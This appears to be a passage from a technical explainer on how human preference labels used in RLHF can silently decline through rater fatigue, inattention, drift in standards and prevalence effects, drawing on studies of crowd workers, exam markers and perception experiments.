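# Detecting unnoticed decline in human feedback while a model is being trained

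## How human judgments train a model, and what it means for them to decline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people judge to be good. A developer pays people to compare pairs of responses, trains a second model to predict which response they will prefer, and then adjusts the language model until its responses score well with that predictor. Developers use RLHF for judgments that nobody can write down as a rule, such as which of two explanations is clearer or whether a refusal was warranted.

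The comparisons come in over weeks or months. During that time, the people making them get tired, change their minds about what a good answer looks like, or leave and are replaced. Some hand the work to an AI system. The figures a developer routinely checks may show none of this, in which case the language model learns from worse judgments than its developer realizes.

A *rater* is a person paid or asked to judge model outputs. A *preference label* records which of two responses a rater judged better. A *reward model* is a model trained on preference labels to score each response.

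### From one comparison to a trained model

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, describes how a rater produces a label. The rater writes a prompt, and two variants of the model each write a response. The rater picks the better response, using written criteria for helpfulness or for safety, then marks how much better it is on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

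A vendor usually sits between that rater and the developer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 for several batches, with much of the earliest batches thrown away while the two sides work out what they want. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that people outside the lab normally don't see. The rater, the instructions, the interface, the vendor and the later data processing together make up the *feedback channel*, and a fault in any of them ends up in the same column of the data file.

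According to Lambert, nearly everyone reduces the rater's graded choice to a pair, with one response chosen and one rejected. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it returns a single number. It learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one. In the final stage, the language model being trained writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Raters never see most of these responses. Meta's raters supplied about 1.4 million comparisons, and after that the reward model judged responses in their place.

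The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels.

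The formula has no term for who is judging, or when. It assumes that each response has one fixed score, so it treats disagreement between two raters, or between one rater's choices a month apart, as random variation around a stable preference. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) instead let the score depend on the rater's state. The reward model then fits an average over the states that were common during data collection. If those states hardly vary, the ordinary formula is fine. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit it, but contains no measurements of raters.

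In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored closely similar material twice on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models, and in 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are scores for single items, and choosing between two concrete responses may well be steadier. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

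### Repeated batches, single labels

Developers usually alternate between collecting labels and training the model, although they could collect all the labels first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process as "rarely a single pass". Meta collected its Llama 2 labels in 14 weekly batches, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar weekly schedule for Anthropic's early work. For Meta's next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new labels on responses from the latest models.

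Training changes the responses being judged. A reward model trained on an early version's clumsy responses has little relevant data for judging a later version's better ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta developed its social chat characters, shows how quickly accuracy falls. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched the raters' choices on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch but 57.2% in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October labels to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%. More frequent rounds of labelling help more, but each requires retraining the models, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that the computation soon becomes onerous.

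The drop from 72% to 57% on fresh data is hard to interpret for anyone monitoring the raters. A healthy process produces such a drop, but a change in the raters' standards between September and October would also produce one. Nie and colleagues have some evidence that the standards didn't change. Adding later batches never noticeably hurt accuracy on earlier ones, which it should have done if the new labels contradicted the old ones. They credit this to keeping their guidelines nearly constant. However, this accuracy check would miss a shift that affected only new kinds of conversation.

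Most comparisons also get only one label. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per pair means labeling fewer pairs. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that it is better to label many examples once when the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. One public dataset used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single label for most of its comparisons. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four labels per pair, but the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) keep one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF collection.

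Collecting one label per pair instead of several seems harmless for training, at least on subjective tasks. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on one randomly chosen label per pair. On test pairs where all three raters agreed, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. When tested on single labels, the second model scored 60.2% and the untrained one 59.0%. Single labels were therefore good enough for training but too noisy to show clearly that it had helped. A test set this noisy is also unlikely to reveal a modest decline, and when only one person has judged a pair, there is no disagreement between raters to notice.

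### What counts as decline

*Silent degradation* occurs when labels come to reflect considered human judgment less well, but routine metrics do not show the decline. A considered judgment is roughly the choice a rater would make after reading both responses properly with the instructions in mind. Routine metrics are those a developer already tracks, such as the number of labels delivered, the reward model's accuracy, or how often raters agree.

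Whose considered judgment matters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Suppose that over six months raters come to tolerate blunter answers. If their job is to answer as the designers would, the change is an error to correct. If they represent a public whose taste has moved in the same way, the new labels are right and the old ones are out of date.

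Even with the target settled, a worse set of labels can come from three quite different changes.

- The same raters may take less care, or apply another standard.
- The pool may change. Imagine that one vendor's raters make the considered choice 85% of the time and another's 70%. If the developer moves from an 80/20 split of the work to an even one, overall accuracy falls from 82% to 77.5%, although no individual has got worse.
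- The items may change. If every rater is right on 90% of clear pairs and 65% of close ones, and the share of clear pairs falls from 70% to 40%, accuracy falls from 82.5% to 75%. Again the raters are as good as they were.

The remedies differ. Rest or retraining might help tired raters and would do nothing about harder items, which call for more opinions per pair.

In real data collection, these changes happen together. Between the first and last weekly batches of *Llama 2*, the volume grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 because Meta kept adding raters and existing raters got faster with practice. The average example nearly doubled in length because Meta asked for longer conversations. The share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different or unsure also rose sharply. Meta attributes this to better models, which left raters choosing between two good answers. That probably explains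 most of the increase, but hurried raters who fall back on "unsure" would also raise this share, and the published totals are not enough to separate the two causes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose three raters judge the same pair and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three make the same mistakes, for example because they all favour the longer answer, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. The raters also never disagree, so the labels look excellent by any measure of agreement.

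Much the same holds when each pair has one label. The reward model then does the averaging by fitting one set of scores to thousands of similar pairs, so scattered errors largely offset one another while errors in the same direction add up. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose conditions shift their chance of preferring a certain kind of response by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a kind of response that should win half its comparisons wins 53% of them, and the reward model gives it a lead of about 0.12 points. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions does not change the 53%.

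Working conditions that raters share also make the shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of n and their labels have a within-group correlation ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the total number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a preference rate near one half grows from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, which makes a three-point shift indistinguishable from sampling noise. The value of ρ is invented for illustration, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

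Some evidence suggests that real errors lean one way. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on the 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The lenient scores may not have been mistakes, because people who judge less consistently might also hold different views. Even so, the inconsistency did not average out in this dataset.

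*Drift* is a lasting change in the standard a rater applies, as opposed to an increase in random error. *Shared drift* is drift by many raters in the same direction. It is the most important case for silent degradation, and it does not reduce agreement among the raters.

### What a monitor can see

Five records, kept alongside each label, decide how much of this anyone can untangle.

| Record | What it allows |
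|---|---|
| Rater identity | Following one person over time; separating a change in people from a change in the pool |
| Timestamp | Placing labels in sequence and matching a shift to a date |
| Item order | Comparing early and late work within a session; finding a bias towards the response on one side |
| Response time | Spotting choices made too fast for the rater to have read both responses |
| Instruction version | Separating a change the developer asked for from one it did not |

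Changes to the rating questions and guidelines are easy to forget. Nie and colleagues revised the questions they put to raters as the product changed, and adjusted the guidelines after one version of the model began to overuse emoji. Without a record of such edits, an intended change can't be distinguished from drift.

Public preference datasets often lack much of the information needed to detect decline. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or time records that their checks need. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, report that timestamps are often available, but they find rater identities unreliable and records of workload, breaks and earlier material usually missing. Better-documented datasets also have limits. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that PRISM records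 demographic and social details about each participant, which help describe the pool of raters but are of little use for detecting fatigue. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset with 3,603 raters in five countries and includes the exact instructions they received. The median rater made 67 comparisons, which is not many for tracing a change in one person's standard.

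Published descriptions seldom fill the gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 labelling tasks from language-technology papers of 2018 to 2025 in *Who Annotates in NLP?* and found that authors often leave out how they trained raters, how they settled disagreements and what level of agreement they reached. Commercial developers disclose less over time. Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, in *Decoding Alignment* and found little on how companies select and train raters, and no disclosure of how they collect human feedback in recent work. The companies presumably hold more detailed logs than they publish, though how much more detailed depends partly on what their vendors record and pass on.

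## Fatigue and inattention

A tired or bored rater still has to pick one of the two responses, and the label looks the same whether the rater read every line or only glanced at the layout. Fatigue temporarily lowers a rater's capacity to do the task, whereas an inattentive rater has the capacity but doesn't use it. Labels alone rarely show whether a rater is tired or inattentive.

### What raters fall back on

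A rater who reads less has to decide by what is visible without reading, such as length, formatting, the opening words or the side of the screen an answer is on. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government site where the public votes between chatbot answers, notes that some of the site's users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. A rater can also stop deciding altogether and repeat their previous choice.

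These shortcuts do different kinds of damage. Suppose raters choose the better response 80% of the time when they read carefully, the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and raters stop reading in a fifth of comparisons. If they then choose whatever is on the left, and the software shuffles the sides, accuracy falls to 74%, but the errors don't favor any kind of response. If they choose the longer response instead, accuracy falls only to 76%, but longer responses win about 65% of comparisons, up from 56% with careful reading. Choosing by length therefore lowers accuracy less, but it trains the reward model to score longer responses higher.

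Real preference data do lean in these directions, though the cause is hard to establish. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), where experts compared legal texts, about 66% of the experts' advantage over chance in preferring the better text was associated with length. But good legal writing is often longer because it covers more edge cases. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response by a margin of 5.1%. A later response may leave a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the responses shown second. Fatigue should make a lean grow during a session and shrink after a rest, so a constant lean is not evidence of fatigue.

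### Decline within a session

Tiredness that builds up over an hour of work should fade with a break. A decline over weeks may persist despite breaks, because it can come from boredom, habit, competing commitments or a changed standard. Radiology shows both time scales. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. It also cites an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainees. Agreement between the trainees' drafts and their supervisors' final versions fell as the day went on and partly recovered around midday, but recovered less towards the end of the week.

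To measure fatigue within a session, a researcher has to make sure the items don't get harder or easier as the session goes on. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) did this by showing social-network profiles in random order to people who had to spot the fakes. Crowd workers got faster over the session, and their accuracy tended to fall. Experts also got faster but lost no accuracy.

Mou and colleagues looked for individual workers whose accuracy fell in CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human labels for small photographs in ten categories such as cat and truck. Each of 2,571 crowd workers labelled 200 images in sequence, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their images than in the first. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, which required 75% correct. One of the nine, who got 9 of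 the 10 checks right, fell to about 15% accuracy around the hundredth image and then recovered. Other workers labelled the same images accurately, so difficulty does not explain the drops.

A worker can pass while declining because the total number of correct checks gives little information about when the errors happened. For example, a worker who is perfect for the first 100 images and 80% accurate for the rest has a 94% chance of getting at least eight of the ten checks right, if each half contains five checks that are as hard as the ordinary images.

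But nine workers are only 0.35% of the pool, and some of their falls may be due to chance. If all 2,571 workers had a constant underlying accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce about one fall of this size. At a constant 90%, roughly one worker in 150 would show such a fall. Mou and colleagues report only the falls. A count of workers who improved by more than ten points would have shown how much of this is noise. The fall to 15% is much too large to be chance, so the analysis establishes that attention checks can miss a serious lapse. It is not evidence that such lapses are common on an easy task of this length.

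*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) reports a steeper decline in work closer to judging model outputs. In that study, 34 volunteers reviewed sets of three sentences written by a language model, accepting or rejecting each set with a swipe. They rejected 31.3% of the first five sets in a session and 6.9% of those after the fiftieth. Median time per set fell from 44.0 to 17.4 seconds. Part of the decline in rejections reflects who works long sessions, since the six volunteers with the most reviews were more lenient overall. But each of those six also rejected fewer sets after the twentieth than before it.

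That looks like fatigue, but the later sets may have contained fewer faults, because the software showed disputed sets and those flagged by earlier reviewers before fresh ones. The volunteers caught about 80% of the errors that Makovska and colleagues had planted. A fall in that rate would have confirmed fatigue, but 109 reviews of planted errors are too few to detect one reliably.

### Decline over a campaign: three raters and 3,565 tweets

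The most detailed record of decline over a labelling campaign comes from a study of sentiment in tweets. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students each label the same 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana that all three speak natively. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. The software recorded the time of each label.

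Abdulmumin and colleagues tracked the raters' consistency with Randolph's kappa, an *agreement coefficient* that measures how often raters give the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It assumes that raters guessing at random would use all the labels equally often, so with five labels, κ = (p − 0.2) / 0.8, where p is the proportion of rater pairs that agree.

Kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the seventh. Raw agreement between two students fell from about 94% to about 68%. More than half of the fall in kappa came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The pooled kappa for the whole dataset was still 0.76, "excellent" by the usual convention, so anyone who saw only that figure would have had no reason to look for a decline.

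Harder tweets don't seem to explain the fall in agreement. Kappa hardly varied with tweet length, and it was the same whether or not software had identified Setswana as the most likely language. Faster labelling doesn't explain it either. The typical gap between a student's labels shrank from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady. Their pace had already levelled off when agreement dropped in the fifth batch. Timings were also nearly identical for tweets on which the students agreed and those on which they disagreed.

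The three students showed some sign of inattentive labelling. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, most consistently for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign of falling engagement. But the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
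|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in live sessions.

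Conferring or copying would explain the table at least as well as shared energy. If shared energy were the cause, agreement should fade gradually as the gap between labelling times grows. Instead it drops sharply after the first minute and is then the same for gaps of minutes and gaps of hours. Two people whose pace differs by two seconds per tweet are a minute apart after 30 tweets, so three students who merely started together should have left many tweets with gaps of a few minutes. Only 120 tweets have gaps of between a minute and an hour, against 901 under a minute, so the students seem to have moved through long stretches in step. A kappa of 0.98 is also very high for a task in which, according to the paper, the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous.

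According to the paper, the students worked independently and could not see one another's labels. The three were from the same institution and could still have talked, although there is no evidence that they did. If they did, the early agreement was inflated and part of the apparent decline was a return to independent judgment. Without the 901 near-simultaneous tweets, pooled kappa falls from 0.76 to about 0.68.

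The time between labels is also confounded with the academic calendar. In the first two batches, the three labels for a tweet came less than a day apart on average, compared with more than 20 days in the seventh. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Tiredness, distraction or diverging standards could each have lowered agreement in those weeks. It would help to compare agreement on tweets labeled almost simultaneously with agreement on other tweets in the same batch, which the released timestamps make possible. However, these tweets have no trusted labels, so the comparison could measure only agreement, not accuracy.

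### Crowd workers who stayed accurate for months

By contrast, a much larger study found almost no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed nearly nine million pieces of work on images from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It followed the workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which meant at least five to seven hours of work and sometimes many weeks.

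Workers' accuracy on image descriptions fell from 97.9% at the start of their time on the task to 96.6% at the end. Their accuracy in writing questions and answers about images fell from 88.4% to 87.5%. Their accuracy in verification, where they checked other people's questions and answers, rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, and they became about 25% faster at it.

Accuracy here meant agreement with the majority of three workers. This is normally a weak standard for detecting decline, because a majority can drift together, but Hata and colleagues tested it in two ways. Their own judgments matched the majority on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and new workers who voted on 15,000 items six months later reached the same decision 99.3% of the time. This is convincing for factual questions about pictures. Preference labels can't be checked the same way, because new raters might agree with the old ones only because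 they share their taste, or disagree only because their taste is different.

The verification figures should be read with more caution. If a worker's own vote is one of the three, as the design implies, it helps decide the answer the worker is judged against. Three people answering by coin toss would each match the majority 75% of the time. Measured this way, a fall in true accuracy from 86% to 80% would appear as a fall from about 88% to 84%, so real declines look smaller than they are.

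Accuracy also did not reflect some loss of effort. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in workers' image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in their questions. Around 7% of the long-term describers and 2% of the question writers eventually submitted stock phrases that were true of almost any picture, and the majority vote counted them as correct.

Workers could leave if they got bored, and only 657 of 2,674 describers and 177 of 3,913 verifiers reached 100 tasks. In a follow-up experiment, Hata and colleagues told some workers their accuracy score and set the minimum for acceptance at 96%. Of 267 such workers, 200 quit once they fell below it. The minimum had little effect on workers' accuracy but did affect their willingness to continue. Stable averages among workers who chose to stay therefore don't show that someone with a quota, or without other work, would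 be equally stable. But those who stayed produced most of the data (94.5% of the descriptions and about two-thirds of the verification votes), so their stability did protect the dataset.

The study also provides little evidence about tiredness within a day, because it orders tasks by how much of their total work the worker had completed. A worker whose accuracy fell every evening and recovered every morning would show no overall decline. The results are therefore compatible with the lapses in CIFAR-10H, and conflict mainly with the idea that months of repetitive work must reduce accuracy.

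### Response times and runs of identical labels

Practice makes people faster without making them worse, so falling response times alone are an unreliable sign that feedback quality is declining. Slow answers aren't necessarily good either. When people answered the same moral dilemmas repeatedly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), the answers that departed from their usual choice took longer on average, presumably because those dilemmas were hard for them. In preference data, *ResponseRank* found that response time was only weakly correlated with how strongly a rater preferred one response (−0.05, after allowing for differences between raters and in text length).

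A quick choice can also be a careful one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of chatbot responses before choosing. One response in the study starts by answering a question about flavouring beef patties, then turns to using mayonnaise as a weapon. A rater can reasonably reject that response without finishing it. Response time is most useful for identifying choices made too fast for anyone to have read even the decisive part of the text, and for comparing a rater's pace with their own earlier pace on texts of similar length.

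Runs of identical labels need a baseline, because careful raters produce them too. If labels arrive in random order and label i makes up a share pᵢ of them, the average run length is

1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

The final Setswana labels were about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. In random order, that mix gives an average run of 1.62 identical labels. A student who labelled 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 even while paying attention, and would trigger the alert that Abdulmumin and colleagues propose for averages above 1.8. The change in the mix of labels might deserve attention, but it could as easily reflect different tweets or a different labelling standard.

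For preference labels, the equivalent is a run of choices on the same side of the screen, which is informative only if the software shuffles the sides. In 200 comparisons, an attentive rater produces a run of eight or more about 0.76 times on average, and a run of ten or more about 0.19 times. A single run of eight is therefore not evidence of inattention, but several in one afternoon are worth checking. This check will not detect a rater who always chooses the longer response.

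### Could stress push many raters in the same direction?

Fatigue might scatter different raters' errors, in which case many of them average out. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. The strain could come from the preference task itself, when prompts involve abuse or self-harm, or carry over from content moderation work for the same vendor. Raters who share a workload would then shift together, so their errors would be less likely to average out.

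This hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and by the paper's own account, direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Strain among workers would not by itself show that their preferences had shifted, let alone in this direction.

The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses rises with cumulative exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records of individual raters, which companies hold. The other four predictions are about how finished models behave, for example that extra warmth is concentrated on prompts about distress. Outsiders can check those, but a positive result would be weak evidence about the raters because a company may have made its model warm on purpose. The hypothesis would be less plausible if raters' preferences stayed stable over time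 after an auditor controlled for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

### Few measurements on preference labels

Few studies have directly measured fatigue in preference labels for language models. Ghafouri and colleagues name time pressure as a cause of snap judgments, but we can't tell from the inconsistency they found in feedback datasets whether the raters were tired.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a rare attempt at monitoring. Seven raters each compared 60 pairs of model-written stories, and the researchers plotted the time each rater spent per pair, in the order the pairs were rated. The raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At the fastest rater's median, reading two stories of roughly 500 words each would require more than 550 words a minute, even if rating them on six dimensions took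 no time. The researchers kept this rater's data, partly because the rater was a professional reader and kept a steady pace throughout.

A steady pace is weak evidence that a rater stayed attentive, since someone who skims every pair can also keep one. Excluding the rater changed the overall results by at most 1.9 points, so any careless judgments did limited harm to that study, but this does not show that the judgments were careful. The comparisons were also used to evaluate models, not to train one. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to place comparable pairs at random early and late in real labelling sessions and check whether the choices get worse.

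## Changes in the standards raters apply

A rater who is rested and reads every word may still choose differently in October than in March, because the rater's own standard has shifted or the whole team's standards have shifted together. Labels may also change because the developer revised the instructions or the rating interface, or because new raters replaced the earlier ones. Most measurements of such changes come from exam marking and laboratory experiments, so applying them to preference labels takes some care.

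### Severity and priorities

Exam researchers mostly study *severity*, a tendency to give lower marks than the work deserves. Eckes, a researcher on language testing, describes it as generally considered the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. Severity drift is a change in a rater's severity over time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, estimates each rater's severity in each period separately from the quality of the work. For a judgment with only two outcomes, pass or fail, Uto's formula reduces to

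P(pass) = sigmoid(1.7 × (θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the work and β is the rater's severity at the time. If θ is 0.5 and a rater's severity rises from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a pass falls from 70% to 50%.

Severity matters less when a rater chooses between two responses, because it lowers both scores by the same amount, β, which cancels in the difference: (r(A) − β) − (r(B) − β) = r(A) − r(B). Severity drift therefore affects safety flags and ratings of single responses, but it does not directly affect which of two responses a rater prefers.

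The weights a rater gives to different qualities can still change. Suppose response A is one point more accurate and response B is one point warmer. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. If the weight on warmth rises to 1.5, the rater prefers A only 38% of the time. Research on exam marking shows how consistently trained people apply a standard over days, months and years, though it doesn't directly measure this kind of drift.

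### How steady are exam markers?

Meadows and Billington, who reviewed research on the reliability of exam marking, call the evidence on changes in severity contradictory. In one of the clearer demonstrations of drift in their review, Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 examiners who marked writing for seven days. Two examiners marked each piece, and at the end the examiners re-marked some scripts from the first day. Ten of the 16 were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Because the examiners marked some of the same scripts again, a change in the quality of the writing can't easily explain the difference.

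Changes over a year can be larger. At California State University, readers graded two essays on a six-point scale, then graded them again a year later when the essays were hidden in a large batch. They gave the same grade only 20% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from random grading. With only two essays, though, the low agreement may be largely due to those essays being unusually hard to grade.

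Experienced raters seem to change their standards less. Judges of students' dramatic performances all changed in severity over a month, but theatre enthusiasts changed nearly twice as much as experts, and novices changed nearly twice as much as enthusiasts.

Other studies in the review found that raters' standards were stable. One followed judges for ten years and found that most kept their personal level of leniency, even though they retrained before each session. Two studies of English school exams found little or no change in severity during the marking period.

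Drift in individual markers can also have little effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift changed students' scores by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. However, essay markers became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Those shifts partly cancel in a total score, but they change the balance between traits, and that kind of change would affect a comparison between two responses.

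If a developer measures each rater's severity only once, corrections based on that measurement may become unreliable as the rater's standards change. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested such corrections on ratings from a US medical licensing exam. They became much less useful over a period of months, and some made the scores worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national exam from 2002 to 2014, found that individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable and difficult to predict from the previous year's values.

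Giving raters feedback on their marking can itself cause drift. Meadows and Billington describe examiners who proved lenient in early checks but severe in later, unannounced ones, perhaps because they had overcorrected.

### Drift that a whole team shares

In the example of accuracy and warmth, suppose every rater starts giving warmth more weight than accuracy. The team used to prefer A by 62% to 38% and now prefers B by the same margin. Two raters judging independently agree 53% of the time both before and after this reversal.

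Observers who train together and discuss difficult cases can settle on their own reading of a definition, and continue to agree with one another while moving away from the manual. Psychologists who train people to record behaviour, such as classroom disruptions, call this *consensual observer drift*.

A recent classroom study shows how hard it is to rule out a change in raters' standards. In *The layer of lesson preparation delegated to AI predicts classroom discourse quality*, six people coded mathematics lessons from four points in a school year. Each coded between 22 and 50 lessons from every point, so a change in who did the coding could not be mistaken for a change in teaching. A second person independently coded 20% of the lessons, and chance-corrected agreement on individual turns of conversation was between 0.69 and 0.75. To test for drift, the researchers repeated their main analyses,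 adjusting for constant differences between coders. But if all six had become more generous during the year, agreement could have stayed the same, and this adjustment would not have removed the change.

Comparing raters with an outside standard can reveal drift they share. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on national English tests for 14-year-olds in England, compared markers' scores with those of an expert panel. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark too severe on average, and new markers 0.9 of a mark too severe. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become more lenient by about a quarter of a mark, and new markers by about half a mark. This shift made both groups more accurate, so drift does not always mean decline.

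Most of the other changes in the report were not statistically significant. But the markers knew when they were being checked and could lose their jobs for poor marking, so their work may have been less steady when they were not being checked.

### When bad responses become rare

Raters who never talk to each other may still drift together if they see the same change in the material. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. After that, the share stayed at 50% for one group and fell in steps to 6% for the other. Students who saw fewer blue dots began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's judgments hardly changed.

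The same thing happened with more complex judgments. In a similar experiment with 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to see more neutral faces as threats, while the others' judgments did not change. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and reviewed short research proposals. Those who saw the share of clearly unethical proposals fall from 33% to 4% rejected more of the ambiguous ones. When Levari and colleagues reversed the dot experiment by making blue dots more common, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

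The effect still occurred when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become less common. In another version, asking students to answer consistently did not reduce the effect. For students who were also offered a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency, the coefficient that measures the effect was about 30% smaller (15.3 against 22.0), so incentives may help somewhat.

Exam markers show a related but shorter-lived effect. Meadows and Billington cite an experiment in which student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Neither warning markers about the effect nor giving them model essays removed it, though in some experiments it faded after markers had read a number of essays.

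When training works, clearly bad responses become rare, which puts raters who flag bad responses in a similar position. The experiments suggest that these raters would start to flag borderline responses they used to accept. This is an inference, because the participants judged dots, faces and research proposals rather than responses from language models.

Suppose that 30% of a model's responses are clearly bad, 30% are borderline and 40% are fine. Raters flag every clearly bad response and a fifth of the borderline ones, or 36% of all responses. Training then cuts the clearly bad share to 5%, while the borderline share stays at 30%. The share of responses that raters flag now depends on whether their standard has changed.

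| Standard after the improvement | Clearly bad responses flagged | Borderline responses flagged | All responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 20% | 11% |
| Wider idea of "bad" | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Narrower idea of "bad" | 90% | 10% | 7.5% |

If raters widen their idea of "bad", the flag rate falls by 16 percentage points instead of 25, and the developer underestimates the improvement. Training on the new flags would also penalise more borderline responses. If many of those are reasonable answers on sensitive subjects, the model could become too cautious.

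The table includes a narrower standard because feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue, with and without feedback on each answer. When blue dots became rare, people widened the category without feedback, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue and even missed some of the bluest. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just done the version with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped.

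Telling raters how they did on tasks with trusted labels might stop them from widening their idea of a bad response, but it might also make them miss rare, serious failures. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every item, so they do not know whether occasional feedback has the same effect. Raters also have written criteria, unlike the students who judged dots, and these may keep their standards steadier.

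### Changes to the instructions or the screen

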